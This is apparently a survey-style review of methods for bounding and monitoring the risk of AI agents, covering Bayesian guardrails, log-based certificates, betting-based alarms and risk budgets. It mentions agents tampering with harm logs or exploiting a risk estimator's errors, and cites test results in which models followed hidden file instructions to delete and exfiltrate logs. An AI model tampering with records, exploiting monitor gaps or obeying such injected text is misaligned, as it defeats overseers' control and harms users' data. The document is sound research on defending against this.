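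The theorem covers only a small part of this range. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so η = 2% would require α below about 0.00002, and the theorem guarantees nothing for α above 0.001. In a separate test without blocking, large values of α still gave high enough estimates far more often than the theorem requires. But this good overall record came from the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, and an agent drawn to high rewards would prefer these arms.

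Even the guardrail that used the true risk allowed many explosions at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each step, not of the whole run. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

### From a threshold to a total bound

The monitor can use the credible set to bound the total chance of failure if it deducts each command's highest credible risk from a running budget δ, instead of comparing that risk with a threshold. With probability at least 1 − η, every deduction is at least the command's true risk, so the total chance of failure is at most δ + η. In the bandit, a budget of 10% would cover 25 actions only if the deductions averaged at most 0.4%.

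A single budget is more cautious than necessary, because the worst theory may differ from one command to the next. Suppose the database move has a 3% risk and the restart none under one credible theory, while under another the restart has a 3% risk and the move none. A single budget has to cover the worst case for each command, which adds up to 6%, even though the total risk is 3% under either theory.

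The monitor can instead keep a separate budget for each theory and deduct that theory's risk figure for every command. It allows a command only if the budget of every credible theory covers it. As long as the true theory stays credible, its budget covers the true risks of all the commands that ran. The bound is still δ + η, and the monitor in this example can allow both commands with a budget of 3%.

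### If the true theory is missing

The proof fails if the true theory isn't on the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a monitor that considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The weights swing back and forth forever, and the monitor repeatedly becomes almost certain of each wrong theory.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, argues that the guarantee then has no approximate version, and that checking whether the list contains an adequate theory amounts to solving the original safety problem. The second point is serious for an agent in an open-ended setting, but the first is too strong, at least for short jobs. Suppose one theory on the list never understates the probability of an observation by more than a factor of 1.01. Its inverse weight can then rise by at most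 1% per step on average. Over 100 observations, the bound on the chance that its weight falls below the limit rises from 2% to 2% × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 5.4%. If the monitor observes failures directly, the theory's risk figures are also too low by a factor of at most 1.01. Over 1,000 observations, however, the same calculation gives a bound far above 100%.

If the agent knows something the monitor doesn't, the theories must also describe how it chooses its commands.

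Bengio and colleagues name several other difficulties. Simple theories that fit the data may predict harm from harmless actions, and no one has yet established a limit on how much this hampers the agent. Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation, and finding the most pessimistic credible theory requires a further search before each action. A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so the method would have to use partial explanations. Somebody has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. And if a neural network estimates the risks, the agent may learn to find its errors.

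An agent could also tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict when data are lost, and another when the log records a loss. As long as the log works, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay credible until the first tampering. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the monitor can block tampering before it happens.

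*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research programme, changes the guarantee. It separates the threshold for a single answer from a limit on the additional risk of a whole deployment, but it measures that risk with the Bayesian probabilities, not the true ones. Its theorem does not cover harm from honest mistakes or whether the data are sufficient to recognise the relevant dangers. Bounding the actual data loss under a monitor still requires establishing whether the data are sufficient.

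### A worst case computed from logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) model the system without a list of theories. An engineer describes it with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write to files or is in a protected directory, and the combination of answers is the state. For each type of action in each state, the engineer also lists the states that could follow. The probabilities of those next states come from logs of earlier runs.

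The logged frequencies are uncertain, so the method considers every set of probabilities close enough to them. For a state and action with k possible next states and n logged outcomes, the absolute differences from the logged frequencies may add up to at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^k-2)\,R}{\eta}},$$

where R is the number of pairs of state and action with uncertain outcomes. With probability at least 1 − η, these confidence sets contain the true probabilities for all pairs at once.

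Baheri and Wei choose n for each pair before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n outcomes. They do this because the usual formulas assume a record length fixed in advance, and an agent that abandons a command after a bad result makes that length depend on the results. If the logs contain fewer than n outcomes, the method treats the probabilities as completely unknown, so any listed outcome could have probability 1.

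The worst-case risk follows by working backwards from the end of the job. With no steps left, the risk V₀ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. With k steps left, it is

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a \text{ allowed}}\;\max_{q \in C(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where C(s, a) is the confidence set for action a in state s. The inner maximum is easy to find by moving up to β/2 of probability from the least dangerous next states to the most dangerous. Suppose an action led to a harmless state in 99% of logged cases and to a state with a 20% remaining risk in 1%. The plain estimate is 0.2%. If β is 0.02, the bad state could have a probability of 2%, and the worst-case risk is 0.4%.

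The algorithm starts by allowing every action. While the worst-case risk from the starting state exceeds the budget, it forbids one action in one state and recalculates the risk. It favors removals that reduce the risk a lot, affect actions a goal-directed agent would rarely use, and keep the goal reachable. It can always meet the budget, because an agent that may only halt has no risk. The same logs can be used to choose the allowed actions and to certify them, because the confidence sets don't depend on which actions are allowed.

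The result bounds the total chance of failure for every agent that uses only allowed actions, because the calculation assumes the most dangerous allowed action in every state. The company can replace the language model without recalculating the bound, as long as the environment, tools and permissions stay the same.

### What the tests found

Baheri and Wei first used a grid of 49 cells with an unsafe block in the middle. Moves went wrong 16% of the time. Each run had 16 steps, the budget was 10% and η was 5%. From 12,000 logged runs, the algorithm produced a list with a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, about an eighth of that. The list forbade 50.5% of the relevant state-action pairs. If the algorithm had used every logged outcome instead of only the first n, the list would have forbidden 25.5%.

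The procedure was then repeated with 100 independent sets of logs at each of two sizes. The exact risk never exceeded the certificate or the budget. This is good evidence that the bound holds in this environment, since a method that failed 5% of the time would pass all 100 trials only 0.6% of the time. The results also confirm that the bound is loose. For the original list, the certificate fell from 0.189 with 3,000 logged runs to 0.023 with 120,000.

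The second environment was a simulated file system. Its logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful scripted agent that never approached either of the two harmful sequences of actions. Baheri and Wei compared several ways of building a monitor from these logs.

| Monitor | Risk with a hostile agent | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Takes logged frequencies as exact | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | 0% | 80.2% |
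| Bayesian limits | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | 4.2% |

The monitor that treated the frequencies as exact certified a risk of zero because it gave dangers missing from the logs a probability of zero. The worst-case method treats the probability of outcomes missing from the logs as unknown, so it doesn't need logged examples of failure. However, its guarantee holds only if the engineer's list of possible outcomes is complete.

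The same monitor then supervised seven agents, six of them built on small Qwen2.5 language models, for 150 runs each. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the monitor, the share of unsafe runs ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the agents. With it, none of the 1,050 runs was unsafe. The largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks without the monitor, and the monitor stopped all of them without reducing the model's success rate of 55.3%. A smaller model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because it went back to get a confirmation it had skipped after the monitor refused an action. These results show that the method works with language models, but they provide little evidence about servers whose dangers nobody has listed, because the researchers had built the file system and knew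 its dangers.

The guarantee also depends on the state and action containing everything in the transcript that affects what happens next. This fails if, for example, an agent has learned from a log file which database moves are dangerous and the state doesn't record that information. Baheri and Wei tested whether the next state still depended on the previous one, given the current state and action, and found no sign of this in either environment. When they removed the fact that records confirmation from the state, the test found a dependence in 4 of 7 pairs. They stress that passing such a test doesn't prove that the state description is good.

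They also calculate how much a small violation can raise the certified risk. If the probabilities for one state and action can differ between histories by a total of ζ, the increase over T steps is at most Tζ/2. In the file system, the largest measured difference was 0.08, which is smaller than chance alone would often produce. If that difference is real, though, it could add up to 40 percentage points over ten steps. Guaranteeing an increase of no more than one point would require ζ to be 0.002 or less, and these logs are far too small to establish that.

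### The price of caution

Both methods rely on an assumption about the world instead of a guess about the risk. The Bayesian monitor can use any kind of observation, but its prior must give the true theory some weight. Baheri and Wei's method requires no prior, but it does require a correct description of the states and enough logs from an environment that behaves like the one in use.

Baheri and Wei's confidence sets require especially many observations to certify that a failure is rare. Suppose a command can either succeed or lose the data, 200 pairs are uncertain, and η is 5%. After 1,000 successes and no losses, β is about 0.134, so the worst-case risk is still 6.7%, more than the server job's whole budget. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses exact binomial limits instead, which give a worst-case risk of about 0.9% with the same allowance for error. Certifying a risk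 of 0.05% would take about 18,000 successes without a loss using the binomial limits, and about 18 million using Baheri and Wei's sets.

Even the binomial limits can be too cautious when data are scarce. *Robust Shielding* took between 10 and 20,000 samples per pair from simulators. In one version of Pac-Man, the smaller samples left so much uncertainty that no monitor could meet the required safety level. Where a monitor was possible, it met the level. With few samples it earned less reward than a monitor given the true probabilities, but with more samples it came close. Monitors built on plain estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level with small and moderate samples. Each result rests on three training runs and 15 test episodes, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates.

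A cautious monitor may also prevent itself from learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that recalculates its limits while the agent collects data. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic monitor assumes 30% and blocks the action, so it never gets the data that might show the action to be safe. An optimistic monitor assumes 10% and allows the action, but the true risk may be over the limit. A company can avoid this choice by testing the command on a copy of the server, where a failure does no harm.

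Recalculating during a run can also let a monitor ignore risk it has already taken. The monitor that Brorholt and colleagues study counts only the risk ahead, so each recalculation starts with a fresh limit. The Bayesian credible set remains valid at every step, so the monitor can lower its charges as evidence arrives while the running budget tracks the risk already used. Baheri and Wei leave updating during use to future work. If their monitor replaced its list halfway through a job with a new one certified at 10% from the current state, it would need a running budget too.

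## Can the monitor find out that its estimates are wrong before harm is done?

The monitor can discover that an estimate is wrong before harm is done only if something other than a failure reveals the error. A test based only on failures can't justify an alarm until at least one has happened, and it usually needs several. A test that also uses earlier signs of trouble can be much faster, but it checks only the part of the risk estimate that those signs relate to.

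### Betting against the estimates

The monitor can test its estimates with the same kind of bet as the reliability certificate. The claim to bet against is now that each command's true risk, given the history, is at most its charge c. The evidence E starts at 1, and after each command it becomes

$$E_{t+1} = E_t\,\bigl(1+\lambda_{t+1}(y_{t+1}-c_{t+1})\bigr),$$

where y is 1 if the command caused a failure and 0 if it didn't. The stake λ, again chosen before the outcome is known, must lie between 0 and 1/c so that the evidence never goes negative. If the claim is true, the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at 20.

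Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this test for any loss between 0 and 1, such as the error of a system that flags unusual inputs. The system's conditions may change in any way, because the claim concerns each step given the history, but the test requires the loss to be known after each decision. They want few false alarms because an alarm may stop a production line or lead to someone being denied a loan.

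The 5% limits the chance of an alarm when the estimates are right, but not the number of failures when they are wrong. For example, a test that always stakes nothing would meet the 5% limit because it would never raise an alarm, but it would also never detect wrong estimates.

Timans and colleagues run one such test for each possible setting of the system and discard a setting when the evidence against it reaches the alarm level. The remaining settings may still be unsafe, because there may not be enough evidence against them yet. The guarantee holds over time for each setting separately, so it doesn't cover a user who keeps switching among the remaining settings.

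### How many failures an alarm takes

Suppose the monitor charges 0.1% for every command and the true risk is 0.3%. Even if the stake is set using the true risk, so that the evidence grows as fast as possible, each failure multiplies the evidence by only 3 and each harmless command multiplies it by 0.998. Three failures bring the evidence to at most 27, so they trigger an alarm only if they happen within about 150 commands. On average, the alarm takes at least 2,300 commands and about seven failures.

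The number of failures hardly depends on how rare they are. Let κ be the ratio of the true risk to the charge. For small risks, each command adds c(κ ln κ − κ + 1) to the logarithm of the evidence on average, and causes κc failures. The logarithm has to reach ln(1/α), so the average number of failures before the alarm is at least about

$$\frac{\kappa\,\ln(1/\alpha)}{\kappa\ln\kappa-\kappa+1}.$$

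| True risk, compared with the charge | Failures before an alarm at 20, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 times | at least 15 |
| 3 times | at least 7 |
| 10 times | at least 2 |

The charge c cancels out. If failures are ten times rarer, the test still needs the same number of them, so it takes ten times as long.

With a larger stake, a single early failure can trigger an alarm. At λ = 38, a failure multiplies the evidence by 39, but each harmless command reduces it by 3.8%. After 18 harmless commands, one failure is no longer enough to trigger the alarm.

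Whatever the stake, the test can't raise an alarm before the first failure, because every factor is at most 1 until then. Nor can other tests that look only at failures. A claim that the risk is at most 0.1% allows for a risk of zero, which would guarantee a clean record, so a test that raised an alarm on a clean record would then always raise a false one. In the server job, the first failure is the loss of the customer database, so the alarm would come too late.

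A run of harmless commands is also weak evidence of safety. If each command has a risk p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless commands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on p. After 1,000 harmless commands, the limit is still 0.3%, three times the 0.1% deducted from the budget for each command. A 5% budget allows only 50 commands at that rate, and after 50 harmless commands the limit is about 6%.

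### What a clean record certifies about a long campaign

If a disaster requires several steps, testing each step separately can support a stronger safety guarantee than testing only the whole sequence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies this for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Testers place an agent at the start of each stage of a harmful task and record whether it gets through. A clean sheet means it never does. But in deployment the agent might make many attempts, and the risk then depends on how much progress it loses when an attempt fails.

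Let B be the number of attempts at single stages, k the number of stages and p₁ to pₖ the chances of passing them. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, it needs an unbroken run through all k stages. Such a run can start at B − k + 1 different moments, so the union bound gives

$$P(\text{task completed}) \le (B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. The number of ways to choose k attempts out of B then replaces the number of moments, and grows much faster.

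They applied this to an earlier evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all 40 tests, ten at each of four stages. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of passing each stage could still be as high as 8.8%, since 0.912⁴⁰ is 2.5%. If failure erases all progress, these results are enough to certify a risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. The gap grows with the length of the campaign. Certifying a risk of at most 0.01% over a million attempts takes about 1,200 tests without a pass in the first case and about 16 million in the second.

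A damaged server often resembles the second case, because a corrupted backup stays corrupted until someone repairs it.

These figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a stage never exceeds the tested chance, whatever has happened before. A shared cause can violate this assumption. Suppose one deployment in ten has a hidden flaw that lets the agent pass every stage. Tests on fresh deployments would show a 10% chance at each stage, and multiplying these would give a 1% chance of passing both stages of a two-stage task, but the true chance is 10%. An agent that learns between attempts could also violate the assumption, and the audit doesn't check whether it holds.

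### Treating every setting as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise

A monitor can assume that every setting is unsafe until evidence shows otherwise, rather than rely on settings that no test has rejected yet. Khosravi and Huo do this in a method that limits the share of bad answers among those a model releases. Their settings are 15 cutoffs on the model's confidence. Each cutoff has its own test, which gains evidence of safety when answers that pass the cutoff turn out to be good. The monitor releases nothing until the evidence certifies a cutoff, and then uses the most permissive certified one. The 15 tests share one allowance for error.

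A program checked the answers. In 480 replayed streams from eight sets of questions, the share of bad answers never exceeded the limit. At one chosen limit for each set, the method released 53% of answers on average. It also stayed within the limit in 100 streams from models that kept training between rounds, and released at least half of the answers in each of the five settings. The streams reuse the same questions in different orders, so they are weaker evidence than independent deployments. When Khosravi and Huo put the questions in difficult orders, the method never exceeded the limit, but it released nothing in 9 of 16 settings.

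Certification takes longer the closer the true error rate is to the limit, and halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the time. The method also requires checking whether the answers it held back were good. For a server monitor, that means finding out whether a blocked command would have destroyed the data, usually by running it on a copy.

### Watching for signs that come before a failure

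Suppose the monitor charges 0.1% because it estimates that a command damages one copy of the database 2% of the time, and that the other copy turns out to be unusable in 5% of those cases. If commands actually damage a copy 6% of the time, the true risk of losing data is 0.3%, as before. But the monitor can now bet on damage to a single copy, which is 20 times as common as data loss, so an alarm takes about 112 commands on average instead of 2,300 and may come before any data are lost. If instead the 2% is right and the 5% should be 15%, the risk is again 0.3%, but counting damaged copies won't detect the error.

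Cao and colleagues build a more general test of this kind for learned barrier certificates. Such a certificate is a barrier function b that gives every state of the system a danger score of zero or more, and its bound on failure holds only if the score is never expected to rise. If the function was learned from data, this condition may be false, or it may become false when the environment changes. The monitor therefore tests it using the change in the score, d, at each step:

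$$E_{t+1} = E_t\,(1+\lambda_t d_{t+1}), \qquad d_{t+1} = b(x_{t+1})-b(x_t).$$

A rising score adds evidence even if the system never becomes unsafe.

The stake depends on recent changes in the score. The monitor keeps a running sum S of the changes and a running sum Q of their squares, and shrinks both by 8% at every step before adding the new values. It stakes S/Q if S is positive and nothing otherwise, and caps the stake at the smaller of 100 and 1/b(xₜ). Because the score can't fall below zero, the second cap keeps the evidence from going negative. Without the shrinking, S would be the present score minus the starting score, so an early fall could hide a later rise.

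The alarm threshold can change during a run of at most K steps:

$$\text{threshold at step } t = \frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}.$$

With a = 1, the threshold stays at 1/α. With a above 1, it starts higher and falls to 1/α, so fewer early fluctuations trigger an alarm and the false-alarm limit still holds. With a below 1, it starts lower, which brings earlier alarms but raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm to αa^{1−K}. Some increase is unavoidable, because Cao and colleagues prove that if a fixed threshold is ever below 1/α, some process that satisfies the barrier condition will cross it with probability above α.

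The first experiment simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. With valid barrier functions, a 5% limit and a constant threshold, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. With two invalid functions, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about 80% of the starting states. With a simpler test, which compares the present score with the starting one, the rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of them. In one of the two systems, about 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe. An alarm here is evidence that the certificate is wrong, whether or not harm follows.

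The most realistic test used a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Cao and colleagues set α to 10%, introduced six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant force on the hand, and counted how often the arm left its permitted workspace in 180 runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints.

| Alarm threshold | Runs that left the workspace |
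|---|---|
| No stopping | 46.1% |
| Starts near 546 and falls to 10 | 36.1% |
| Stays at 10 | 22.2% |
| Starts near 3.7 and rises to 10 | 10.6% |

The most sensitive threshold worked best. Its theoretical limit on false alarms is 27%, but the monitor raised no alarms on fault-free runs in this test. In many of the cases the monitor missed, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. With stopping, 5.6% of the faulty runs completed their task, compared with 6.7% without it. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the arm's movements, 56.1% completed the task and 0.6% left the workspace.

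### Early warnings for language-model agents

Nobody has a barrier function for a typical language-model agent, but another model can score the agent's progress after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) turns these scores into an alarm. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. The test divides the probability of the scores so far among failed runs by their probability among successful runs. If this ratio is exact, it is an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α stops at most a share α of successful runs.

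Calibrated scores alone don't limit the share of successful runs that a monitor stops. Suppose 10% of runs succeed and the scoring model gives every run a 10% chance of success. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a monitor that stops any run with a score below 20% will stop all the successful ones.

In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate the ratio from earlier runs, so they set the threshold from data. They take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest estimated ratio in each, and choose a threshold that nearly all of these values stay below. With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful runs. With a 40% limit, the methods compared as follows on questions from HotpotQA, which require an agent to combine several documents.

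| Rule for stopping a run | Good runs stopped | Bad runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Score, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold set from data | 31% | 78% |

Sadhuka and colleagues' method detected far more bad runs than the other rule that stayed within the limit. It still let 22% of bad runs finish, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. They note that a user can swap the two hypotheses and limit missed failures instead. For the server job, setting the threshold would then require at least 116 runs that lost data, and those could be done only on copies.

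Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, look for trouble in the steps themselves. An agent may retrieve the wrong document or get a bad result from a tool and still write a convincing answer. Their method scores the risk of each step and combines the scores into

$$S = 1-(1-S_1)(1-S_2)\cdots(1-S_T).$$

The monitor accepts a run if S is below a cutoff calibrated on earlier runs. The paper also describes an alarm, based on an e-process, that can stop a run midway, but reports no separate results for it. The alarm needs a measured loss at each step, which may not be available until someone checks the work.

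In the paper's most realistic test, a scripted agent retrieved passages and used a counting tool, and conditions became much harder halfway through. The target was that at most 8% of runs should be both accepted and faulty. After the change, that share was 35.5% for a rule that looked only at the final answer and 5.5% for the full method. The full method met the target mostly by accepting very few runs. It intervened in 86.4% of runs and accepted the other 13.6%, so the faulty 5.5% made up about 40% of the runs it accepted.

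### When the monitor's response changes the data

An alarm usually triggers an intervention, which changes the data the monitor sees next. Han and Qu (2026) tested this in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, using forecasts of weather, traffic, electricity use and power transformer temperature. A filter corrected a fixed model's forecasts and learned from its own errors. The monitor ranked each new error among the last 250 and bet that too many would rank high. If the errors were exchangeable, the standard version of this test would raise an alarm in at most 5% of runs.

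On unaltered real data, all 135 runs raised an alarm, when at most about seven should have. The code wasn't the cause, because it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs when given independent artificial errors. But when Han and Qu fed the whole system artificial data in which conditions never changed, all 60 runs raised an alarm.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found two causes of the alarms. In the artificial data, the filter was still learning how noisy its forecasts were, so its error scores rose slowly, which looked like a deterioration. Fixing the noise estimate cut the alarms to between 1 and 3 of 60 runs, but every run on the real data still raised one.

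The second cause was overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes, and one surprise affected many scores in a row. In a simulation that changed only the overlap, the number of runs with an alarm rose from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score on the real data cut the share of tests that raised an alarm from about 65% to about 4%. A server monitor would make the same mistake if one disk fault caused errors after many commands and the test counted each error as a separate surprise.

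The response to the alarms then made the filter perform worse. Each alarm made the filter adapt more aggressively for 50 steps, and during a disturbance in the weather data, new alarms came every 5 to 10 steps and kept this response active. With one forecasting model, the peak error was 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With the other two models, the system became unstable in all six runs. Han and Qu traced the instability to the part of the response that reset the filter's uncertainty. For the server, the response to an alarm should therefore be safe even if the alarm is false. Switching to the fallback meets this condition as long as the monitor has kept its 0.5% reserve.

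Adaptation can also hide a real problem. Han and colleagues found that the filter adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again. The uncorrected model's errors stayed high, so they were a better signal to monitor.

A betting test can remain valid after the monitor intervenes if the claim being tested concerns each command's risk given the history, since that history can include earlier alarms and blocked commands. But the monitor mustn't record a blocked command as one that ran harmlessly. In the example with a charge of 0.1%, 1,000 such entries would cut the evidence of danger by a factor of about seven and delay the alarm. In a test that certifies safety, the same entries would add evidence of safety, so the monitor could certify a dangerous setting.

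### The harm that happens before the alarm

If the monitor switches to the fallback at the alarm, the total chance of failure is at most δ plus the expected sum of the undercharges up to that point. For example, if the monitor charges 0.1% for each command but the true risk is 0.3%, every command before the alarm adds 0.2 percentage points to this bound.

In a single job, the risk budget limits the damage long before the alarm does. A 5% budget allows 50 commands, so the chance of losing data is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%, whether or not the monitor runs a test. The alarm mainly protects later jobs. If the company runs the same job on many servers, a test based on losses raises an alarm after about 46 jobs, when about seven databases have been lost. A test based on damage to single copies takes about 112 commands, so it raises an alarm during the third job. The chance of losing data within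 112 commands is about 29%, compared with 11% if the estimates had been right.

This works only if the evidence carries over between jobs. Cao and colleagues reset their accumulated evidence to 1 at the start of every episode, which limits false alarms per episode. On the server, a test for lost data that restarted with each job could never reach three losses, because the first loss ends the job.

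Carrying evidence over delays the alarm when the estimates are right at first and become wrong later. While the estimates are right, the evidence tends to shrink because the test bets against them. After 10,000 commands at the claimed risk of 0.1%, a test with the stake used above typically has evidence of only about 0.0001. If the risk then rises to 0.3%, an alarm takes about 9,300 more commands and 28 losses, four times as many of each as with a new test.

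The monitor can limit this delay by starting a new test with every job and adding up the evidence from all of them. If the test for job k starts with 1/(k(k + 1)) instead of 1, the starting amounts sum to at most 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the number of earlier jobs. After 100,000 good commands, or 2,000 jobs, an alarm would take about 14,000 commands, compared with about 72,000 for a single test run from the beginning. Even the shorter delay would mean about 42 lost databases, so the company would still need a sign that comes before the losses.

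## Do risk budgets built for language-model agents carry a true bound?

Most risk budgets built for language-model agents do not carry a true bound. In 2026 researchers proposed several monitors that keep a running risk budget for such agents. Only one, an insurance-style runtime, has a theorem that implies a bound on the total chance of failure, and its author has not yet tested the assumption behind it. Another system has a sound bound, but it limits error in a model's output, not harm.

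The term "risk budget" can mislead, because it sometimes means a cap on each step rather than a total that gets used up. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, the risk budget is the highest acceptable probability that a change to the network breaks a rule. The same cap applies to every change, however many came before it.

### A budget of danger scores

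*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose budget starts at 20 points and falls with each step by an amount that depends on a danger score. The score combines keyword rules with a language model's judgement. Under the rules alone, reading a file can score as little as 0.4, while an irreversible command that matches several danger keywords scores at least 26.

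Before a step runs, the monitor samples 200 possible outputs, scores them and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If that average fits within the remaining points, the step runs. Otherwise the agent has to try something else, and after a few refusals the monitor ends the run with a safe reply.

The monitor checks the budget before each step but deducts points afterwards, based on what happened. A dangerous step that turns out well uses almost none of the budget, which has much the same effect as refunding risk once the agent has survived it. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of scoring 40 and otherwise scores 0.4. The worst 5% of the samples average about 8, so the monitor allows the command as long as 8 points remain. The agent can then run about 30 such commands, with a 26% chance that at least one ends badly.

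The method does not convert 20 points into a probability. Pan and colleagues chose 20 because it balanced safety and usefulness well in their tests. The sampling can also miss rare dangers, since an outcome with a probability of 0.1% is absent from 200 samples 82% of the time.

The monitor did make attacks less successful. In a direct attack, the malicious instruction is in the request to the agent, and in an indirect attack it is in data the agent reads.

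| Attack and model | Success without a defence | Success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, Llama3-70B | 87.75% | 43.50% |
| Direct, GPT-5.2 | 69.80% | 48.40% |
| Direct, average of four models | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Indirect, Llama3-70B | 45.50% | 13.95% |
| Indirect, average of four models | 48.60% | 29.73% |

The agents remained about as useful when nobody attacked them. The budget seems responsible for much of the gain, because when Pan and colleagues removed the budget check, direct attacks on Llama3-70B again succeeded 87.75% of the time.

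These rates still don't bound the total chance of failure. They are averages over a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker can repeat whichever ones work. They also don't account for how many attacks an agent will meet. On AgentDojo, another benchmark, the monitor cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 47.51% to 3.93%. But if an agent met 20 independent attacks, each with a 3.93% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 55%.

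A robustness test by Pan and colleagues has a similar gap, because it used random errors, which are much less of a threat than errors that an agent or attacker seeks out. When they corrupted 10% of the danger scores at random, the average success rate of direct attacks rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%.

### A price for every action

The insurance-style runtime charges for each action before it happens. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* defines an action's price as the extra risk it carries compared with a safe default. If the action is sending an email, the default might be saving a draft. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the operator can't choose one to make an action's price look low.

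The runtime then applies the charging rule. Let p be the true price of an action, or zero if the action is safer than its default. If the starting budget is B₀, the theorem states that

$$P\Bigl(\sum_{\text{actions run}} p \le B_0\Bigr) \ge 1-\eta,$$

provided that, with probability at least 1 − η, the charge is at least the true price for every action the runtime evaluates. The proof is short. The charges can't sum to more than B₀, and if every charge is high enough, the true prices can't either.

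The assumption is much harder to satisfy than the theorem is to prove. It must hold even for actions the agent picks in response to earlier prices and refusals, including any it picks because they are underpriced. Ordinary conformal calibration doesn't ensure this, because the agent's choices depend on the prices, and the paper leaves the general problem open. The paper calls its result a reserve accounting guarantee and doesn't claim that outcomes improve.

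If the company uses failure probabilities as the costs and the fallback as the safe default, the total chance of failure is at most B₀ + η plus the fallback's risk at the start.

Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, builds a working system whose budget is an amount of possible loss. The language model has no passwords for the database or the payment system and can only propose actions. The runtime sorts each proposal into one of seven classes, such as reading data, destroying data or making a large payment. It then sets a charge, reserves that amount from the budget and issues a permit that works only if the state of the world hasn't changed since it set the charge. If the budget doesn't cover the charge, the runtime carries out a safe default instead, which for deleting a table is to log the proposal. The runtime does not refund a charge when an action turns out well.

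This version has its own guarantee. Let Lₛ be the extra loss from action s and cₛ the charge for it. If

$$P(L_s > c_s \mid H_s) \le \alpha_s \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\dots \le \alpha,$$

then by the union bound the total extra loss stays within the total charges at every moment with probability at least 1 − α. The charges can't exceed the budget, so the chance that the total extra loss ever exceeds the budget is at most α.

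That is a true bound on the total chance of failure if a failure costs more than the whole budget. Suppose the customer data are worth $1 million and the budget is $10,000. The probability of losing the data is then at most α, so α is the company's real risk budget, and the $10,000 only limits smaller losses. Chen divides α evenly among the commands, so with α = 5% and 100 commands, each command gets 0.05%. If a command has more than a 0.05% chance of destroying the data, its charge is at least $1 million, and the runtime refuses it.

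Such small shares are hard to calibrate. To set a charge that the loss exceeds at most 0.05% of the time, a standard conformal method requires at least 1,999 comparable past cases. Chen does not test whether the charges reach their stated coverage and leaves that to later work. The runtime also charges nothing for reading data, adding data or making small payments. The bound therefore assumes that these actions do no harm, but adding data, for example, could fill up a server's disk.

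The experiments mostly test whether the runtime enforces the budget. Chen collected 360 runs in which three language models worked on a database, then replayed the models' proposals under different budgets.

| Budget | Average loss | Runs with a destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,250 | $0 | 0% |
| 6,250 | $227 | 0% |
| 6,500 | $947 | 53.3% |
| 8,000 | $948 | 53.3% |

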